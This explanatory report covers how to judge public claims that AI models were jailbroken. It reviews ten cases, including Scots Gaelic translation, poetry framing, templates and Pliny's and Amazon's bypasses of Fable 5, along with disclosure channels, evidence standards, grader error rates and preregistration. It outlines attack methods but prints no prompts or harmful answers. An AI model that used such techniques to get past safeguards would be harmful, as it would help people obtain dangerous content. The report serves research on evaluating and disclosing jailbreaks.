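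Experts would then read the answers without knowing their source. The tester could mix the jailbroken answers with answers compiled from public sources and the best answers from a weaker model, all in the same format. If the experts didn't rate the jailbroken answers as more accurate or more useful than the others, the jailbreak would have provided no measurable uplift on those requests. At least two experts should rate each answer separately, because specialists disagree. When FAR.AI asked pairs of experts to review its 180 most technical requests, they were divided over some of those on chemistry and explosives. Those experts assessed the requests, though, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the models' answers were correct.

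A researcher can prove possession of a prompt on a certain date without showing it to anyone, by means of a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. The researcher publishes

hash = H(prompt + random characters)

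somewhere that reliably records the date. The random characters prevent other people from guessing the prompt and confirming the guess by hashing it. Later, the researcher gives the prompt and the random characters to a tester, who runs the function again and checks that the result matches.

Barton-Cooper says that the template slightly predates the similar one that Pliny published for GPT-5.2. A dated hash would have proved this, but not that the template worked or that Barton-Cooper wrote it. A dishonest researcher could also publish hashes of 50 prompts and later reveal only the one that succeeded, so the number of hashes matters. Hashes are more useful when researchers also hash the list of requests, the model versions and the scoring rule before a test, because they can then preregister it without making anything dangerous public.

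### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

A researcher who doesn't want to publish a dangerous prompt has to find a company willing to receive it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in August 2026.

| Company | Where to report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, and a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
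| Anthropic | A similar bounty | Acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement, which still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic | HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid, and limited to one subject and one model |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety issues | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |
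| Meta | No dedicated channel | Jailbreaks fall outside its vulnerability programme |

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic launched the programme on HackerOne, a service through which companies receive security reports. Its terms are the best in the table. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons because the Fable 5 suspension put it under pressure, not because hacking is less dangerous. That is plausible, but full prompts that help with biological weapons are also unusually dangerous to have in circulation.

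Non-disclosure agreements are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who submits such a jailbreak to OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty program may not be allowed to warn the other affected companies, because the terms don't clearly permit it.

The companies have reason for these restrictions, since criminals can use a published prompt until the company fixes the problem. Even after a fix, the prompt may still work on a competitor's model or suggest a variation that works on the original. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and to tell governments and other affected companies at any time. These terms would protect the public about as well as the present ones do, and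 remove most of the secrecy that mainly protects companies' reputations.

Google says instead that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may be true of making a model robust in general, but Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks. Even a company that needs longer would benefit from knowing what to work on.

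### Safe harbour and a shared clearing house

Researchers can also get into trouble for testing at all. Asking a model for weapons instructions usually breaks the company's terms of use, even if the researcher's purpose is to report the answer. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for ordinary software flaws in good faith, which is known as safe harbour. But they often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer it, so a jailbreak researcher can't be sure of being protected. The usual penalty is probably a suspended account, which can end a study halfway through.

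More than 30 AI researchers have proposed that companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. Shayne Longpre of MIT, the proposal's lead author, described the present situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" in *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, an article posted by the MIT Media Lab.

Companies could reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions that a real researcher can easily meet but an attacker would find awkward, such as registering before testing, keeping full records, and reporting any success within a few days. A company or an independent tester could also use those records to see how many attempts had failed, which would help with the problems of evidence. A promise from one company would protect a researcher only from that company, so some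 legal protection would be useful for tests like Barton-Cooper's, which involve seven companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearing house to receive reports, notify every affected company at once, and set a deadline after which the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done something similar for software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, already pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models, but it isn't neutral because it also has a scanner business.

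A clearing house can't make a company reply. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its mistakes. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT had described several ways past the safeguards of its chatbots, and according to the headline, a jailbreak still works. This is only the researcher's account, but if it is accurate, even the company with the most open programme can leave a report made with CERT collaborators unanswered. In ordinary software security, researchers handle this by telling the company that they will publish the finding after a deadline, whether or not it responds. With a working jailbreak, the researcher would still have to leave out the prompt.

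## What the cases share, and the evidence each kind of claim needs

Ten prominent claims from 2023 to 2026, two of which Anthropic made in its own defence, rested on very different evidence.

| Case | Claim | Sample | Baseline | Judge | Disclosed | Who checked | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Scots Gaelic, 2023 | Rate | 520 requests | Same requests in English | People, for engagement only | Method, request list, opening of a reply | Another team, on one request | Fewer refusals; useful help not shown |
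| Varied settings against a rival attack, 2023 | Comparison | 100 requests | Rival got one answer, not 392 | Trained classifier | Method and requests | Another team, which repeated much of it | Llama 2 could be jailbroken; superiority not shown |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Rate, comparison, cause | 50 requests | Five other models; no test without the attack | Classifier, then people | Method, request list | Nobody re-ran it; others ran similar tests | R1 was easy to jailbreak, but so were others |
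| Poetry, 2025 | Rate | 20 poems; 1,200 converted requests | Prose, for the 1,200 only | Three AI models, some human checks | One harmless poem | Nobody independent | Rise from 8 to 43% |
| Anthropic's classifier test, 2026 | No universal jailbreak found | 198,000 attempts | Model without safeguards | AI grader | Attempts, hours, pass mark | No published outside check | True of those testers; not proof that none exists |
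| Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots, 2026 | Existence, worded as general failure | A few screenshots | None | Pliny | Screenshots | Anthropic only | A narrow bypass is likely |
| Anthropic's reply to Pliny, 2026 | Low severity | Not stated | Public information | Anthropic | Conclusions only | Nobody | Plausible but unverified |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Existence, then severity | Code with known and planted flaws | Other models, in Anthropic's later test | Known answers | Nothing by Amazon | Anthropic and a reviewer it chose | The bypass; serious uplift not shown |
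| Barton-Cooper's template, 2026 | Rate | 179 requests, 23 models | Direct requests | AI model; one biologist for some answers | All results, no prompt | Nobody independent | Strong evidence for some models |
| Pliny's secret technique, 2026 | Existence, on all models | None published | None | Pliny | An announcement | Nobody | Nothing yet |

Most of the claims here that a jailbreak existed have held up. GPT-4 did refuse less often in Scots Gaelic, and Anthropic came to accept that Amazon had got past a safeguard. Pliny's two claims remain open because no outsider has had the material to check them. The ten claims were all well known and aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of jailbreak claims are true in general.

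The numbers were less reliable. Sample size mattered for the comparison of DeepSeek R1 with Llama, but the other disputed figures depended mainly on what counted as success, how many attempts each attack got, or which prompts the researchers had kept. Testing more requests in the same way would have made those figures more precise but not more accurate.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the consortium also reused known attacks and sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They attribute this to different definitions of success, newer models, and attacks that don't transfer from the model they were designed for. Fang and colleagues had come much closer to the published rates by matching the original conditions. The two results are compatible and suggest that many published rates were measured honestly but that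 readers apply them too widely.

Claims about severity had the least support. Barton-Cooper asked a biologist to read some of the answers, but none of the researchers who announced a jailbreak publicly seems to have compared the model's help with what a search engine would provide. Anthropic's denial was no easier to check than Pliny's claim.

### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

A researcher who claims less needs less evidence.

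| Evidence | Existence | Rate | Comparison | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model, date and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both sides | Yes |
| Attempts | One complete success | All, including failures | All, for both sides | All, to show reliability |
| Limit on attempts per request | Not needed | Stated | Same for both sides | Stated |
| Baseline | Direct request refused several times | Success rate without the jailbreak | Same baseline for both sides | Help from public sources and other models |
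| Judge | A person who reads the whole answer | Error rates measured on the study's own replies | Error rates for each model and attack | Specialists who don't know each answer's source |
| Held-out prompts | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the claim covers a whole subject |

A claim to have found a universal jailbreak needs more evidence than an ordinary existence claim, because it is about many requests. The researcher should define "universal" and then test the technique on held-out prompts from every subject the claim covers.

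The settings used in a test can matter as much as which model was tested. Timm and colleagues give the week in which they tested each model and how much reasoning they allowed it. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning throughout, but screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so readers who know the settings can rule out this difference as the reason Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

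A list of every attempt lets other people recalculate a success rate under a different rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who study how success rates are reported, acknowledge that their records don't fully specify which replies each judge received. Automated tests can save all of this with almost no effort, and a freelancer working by hand can at least keep a tally.

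Held-out prompts need care too. Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose the settings for each attack on about 15 requests and took their results from 264 others. They later discovered that one of the eight models they were testing had also helped write the prompts for one attack. They kept the result, disclosed the overlap, and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't have changed the model's grade. Disclosing a mistake and checking its effect in this way is more useful to readers than reporting no mistakes.

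The same benchmark shows why researchers should check a judge on the replies they are reporting. On 859 answers that people had labelled, the automated judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At those error rates, it should flag at least about 37.9 per cent of any set of answers, even if all of them are safe. But it flagged only 18.65 per cent of the answers to jailbreak prompts in the benchmark, so the usual correction for a judge's errors would put the share of unsafe answers below zero. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much smaller.

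The labelling was also uneven. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed closely on which were unsafe, but one person labelled the rest. Maple, Yucel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error rate is too high and that the labels need more work. Unlike most companies and researchers, they did not publish each model's results for each type of harm, because they couldn't yet give an honest margin of error.

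A comparison needs matching conditions for both sides, and those conditions should resemble real use. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's study of closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that adding long conversations to single-message tests changed the models' ranking. A claim that one company's model is safer than another's should therefore say how long the conversations were. Matching the number of answers may not be enough either, because some attacks use other AI models to write each prompt and cost far more per answer.

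Results can be puzzling even with a carefully matched baseline. In the MLCommons test, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent without an attack to 18.65 per cent with one, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those three may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread disguised answers. Somebody has to read the answers to determine which explanation is right.

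To assess severity, reviewers should judge an answer's substance and ignore its tone. Souly and colleagues told their human graders to look for subtle factual errors, to ignore disclaimers that didn't affect the content, and to give no credit for general, harmless information. Specialists need the same instructions and a set of comparison answers. A company can't skip this step by assuming that jailbroken answers are poor, because Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

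A company that reports finding no universal jailbreak should define both an attempt and a success. The appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this fairly well. It counts attempts only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time, which leaves out people who may have been using the programme for something else. An answer passed if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, which is a looser standard than matching that model's detail. Participants reported their own development time, so the total hours are less reliable than the number of attempts.

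### A report form and a dated plan

Researchers can use an existing format to report a jailbreak. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE. Most systems asked only for the model's name, or left further details to an open-ended box. Developers said they also needed to know the version and how the user had accessed the model, since Claude, for example, is available in several modes and inside other companies' products.

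The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It opens with yes-or-no questions, including whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The answers determine which fields appear next. A reporter can download the finished report without the service storing it, or send it to several companies and agencies at once.

The form suits a warning better than a claim about how often a jailbreak works. The categories of information that Longpre and colleagues compared include steps to reproduce a flaw and supporting evidence, but none is specifically for failed attempts, a baseline or the judge. Four optional questions would collect most of the missing information: how many attempts the researcher made, what happened without the jailbreak, who or what judged the answers, and whether another model gave the same help.

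Researchers who want to publish a success rate can also preregister the test. No proposal for preregistered red-teaming seems to be in wide use, but researchers could adapt one from a neighbouring field. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) address the problem that scientists who use language models to label data can keep rewording their instructions until they get the result they want. Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, because scientists can try everything on the model before registering. The paper therefore proposes that they register the full procedure and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

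In one of the team's tests, a dishonest researcher wanted to show that AI had written peer reviews that predated public chatbots. In the other, the researcher wanted to show that an intervention had cut people's calorie intake, although no intervention had taken place. Across 20 models, the manipulation failed to carry over to the next model about 73 per cent of the time in both tests. The team preregistered its own study on March 25, 2026. Of seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six failed to produce one on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20.

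A jailbreak researcher could similarly fix the attack, the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, then wait for the next model. Barton-Cooper did something close to this by accident, finishing the template months before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. If the attack succeeded on the new model, that would be convincing evidence that it works beyond the models used to develop it. A failure wouldn't refute the original claim, because the jailbreak might work on only one model, or the company may have blocked it since. The researcher also needs a precise rule for choosing the next model. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria that a third party could apply to any new release, so that the researcher can't skip an inconvenient one.

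### How much a piece of evidence should change a reader's mind

Evidence is useful when people would see it more often if a claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose 2 per cent of the jailbreak claims made in a model's launch week concern a severe universal jailbreak. That percentage and those in the table are illustrative. Each row starts from the original 2 per cent.

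| Evidence | Seen in severe cases | Seen in other cases | Chance that the case is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| The company denies it | 70% | 90% | 1.6% |
| A third party gets similar answers with the same prompt | 80% | 50% | 3.2% |
| A third party confirms a severe universal jailbreak | 80% | 2% | 45% |
| A third party tries to confirm one and fails | 20% | 98% | 0.4% |

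Among 1,000 such claims, 20 are severe and 980 are not. Screenshots accompany 18 of the severe ones and 588 of the others, so a screenshot is very weak evidence that a claim is severe. The third party confirms 16 of the severe cases and wrongly confirms about 20 of the others, so about 45 per cent of the cases it confirms (16 of 36) are severe. A company's denial changes the odds slightly less than a screenshot, because companies often deny severe jailbreaks too.

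The value of a third party's confirmation depends heavily on what they test. Rerunning the same prompt will also confirm many minor jailbreaks, so it does little to distinguish severe ones. To reach 45 per cent, the tester has to try held-out prompts across a subject and have specialists read the answers.

The 45 per cent figure also depends heavily on how often the tester wrongly confirms a case. It would fall to about 25 per cent if the tester wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the other cases instead of 2 per cent, and rise to about 77 per cent if the tester wrongly confirmed only 0.5 per cent. A second confirmation would raise it from 45 per cent to about 97 per cent, but only if the two testers made their mistakes independently.

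Nobody knows the real percentages. A government institute that regularly received reports could start to estimate them by recording what evidence came with each report and how the claim turned out.

### Advice for companies, journalists and policymakers

A company that receives a report should try to reproduce the jailbreak on the version the researcher used before patching it, and save the results. If the attack is too dangerous to leave working, the company can fix the public product and keep a private copy of the old version for testing. Even a minor jailbreak means that a safeguard failed, and the company will be more believable about severity if it admits this.

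When a company rejects a public claim, it should publish its reasons in enough detail for someone to disagree with them. In the dispute over Pliny's screenshots, Anthropic could have identified the answers that came from Opus 4.8, explained how it knew, and named the public sources that contained the rest, without repeating anything dangerous.

Outsiders should also be able to check the company's evidence. Maple, Yucel and colleagues argue that verification shouldn't depend on "developer self-attestation alone". MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, but it keeps them for authorised reviewers, along with the replies, human labels and scores. So far a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. That is a modest start, but the arrangement shows that outsiders can check evidence that isn't public. A company could use it for its own robustness claims, provided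 that it doesn't choose all the reviewers.

Journalists can get most of what they need by asking what exactly the researcher says happened, how many tries it took, what the researcher compared it with, and who else has confirmed it. They should ask the company the same questions about its denial. If nobody has confirmed the claim by the deadline, they can still run the story, with the uncertainty stated in the headline as well as the final paragraph. Early in the Fable 5 case, a journalist could have accurately reported that a well-known jailbreaker had posted answers apparently from the model, that Anthropic attributed some of them to a weaker model, and that neither had published enough to settle the dispute.

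Reporters should always give the number of requests and the baseline with a success rate. For the poetry study, "from 8 to 43 per cent on 1,200 requests" is only slightly longer than "62 per cent", and it is the better-supported result. Reporters should also avoid adding a severity claim that the researcher didn't make, such as calling an answer a recipe for a weapon when no specialist has read it.

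Policymakers have to act before they know everything, so they should start with steps they can easily reverse. They could ask the company to block the technique, switch off the affected function, or limit it to verified users for a few days. If the possible harm is great enough, even a 3 per cent chance of it could justify a short pause, but not leaving a product offline for weeks while nobody tests the claim.

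The government should start independent tests the same day, and the tests should include harder tasks and other companies' models. CNAS's range of responses, from a patch to ending public access, gives officials a sensible sequence to follow, and a severity scale can help them choose a response. Officials should publish a summary of the results with any order that stays in force after the tests.

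### Objections to strict standards

Strict standards could silence unpaid researchers, who may not have the money for thousands of requests or a biologist to consult. Companies are already hard to reach. Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted more detail. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. If companies refused to read anything without a baseline and a validated judge, they would miss real jailbreaks.

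The evidence should fit the claim, whoever makes it. An independent researcher with one complete transcript can say that the model answered a request it should have refused, and that is a useful finding. Saying how often this happens or how dangerous it is takes more work, but someone else can do that work. Companies and public institutes have the staff to measure a rate or assess severity, and they should expect to do so when an outsider brings them a credible example.

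Standards could also delay an urgent warning. Preregistration for the next model may take months, and a specialist review may take weeks. Neither should hold up a private warning to the company, which a researcher can send within the hour. If the company doesn't respond and people are at risk, it is also reasonable to publish a short warning that leaves out the prompt and says what is still unknown. Safe harbour would make both kinds of warning easier to give.

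It is harder to stop strict standards from favouring developers. A developer has usage logs, old versions and a copy of the model without safeguards, while an outsider may lose the chance to repeat a test as soon as the developer patches the product. The developer could then dismiss a true claim because the outsider can't supply evidence that only the developer holds.

Two rules would limit this. First, a claim that falls short of the standard is unproven, and nobody should report it as refuted. Second, whoever holds a piece of evidence should have to produce it, at least to an independent reviewer. If a company says a weaker model wrote an answer but won't let anyone see the record, its denial deserves about as much weight as a screenshot.

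The evidence required should also depend on what the claim will be used for. A private report needs only the model, the date, the prompt and the complete answer. A mistaken report wastes some of an engineer's time, so companies should accept even reports that are probably wrong. A public claim affects reputations and other people's decisions, so it should come with the evidence that its kind of claim needs.

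A government order that takes a product away from millions of people needs the most support: independent reproduction of the jailbreak, a comparison with other available models, and written reasons. In an emergency, officials may have to act before they have all of that, but the order should then lapse after a few days unless testers confirm the danger.
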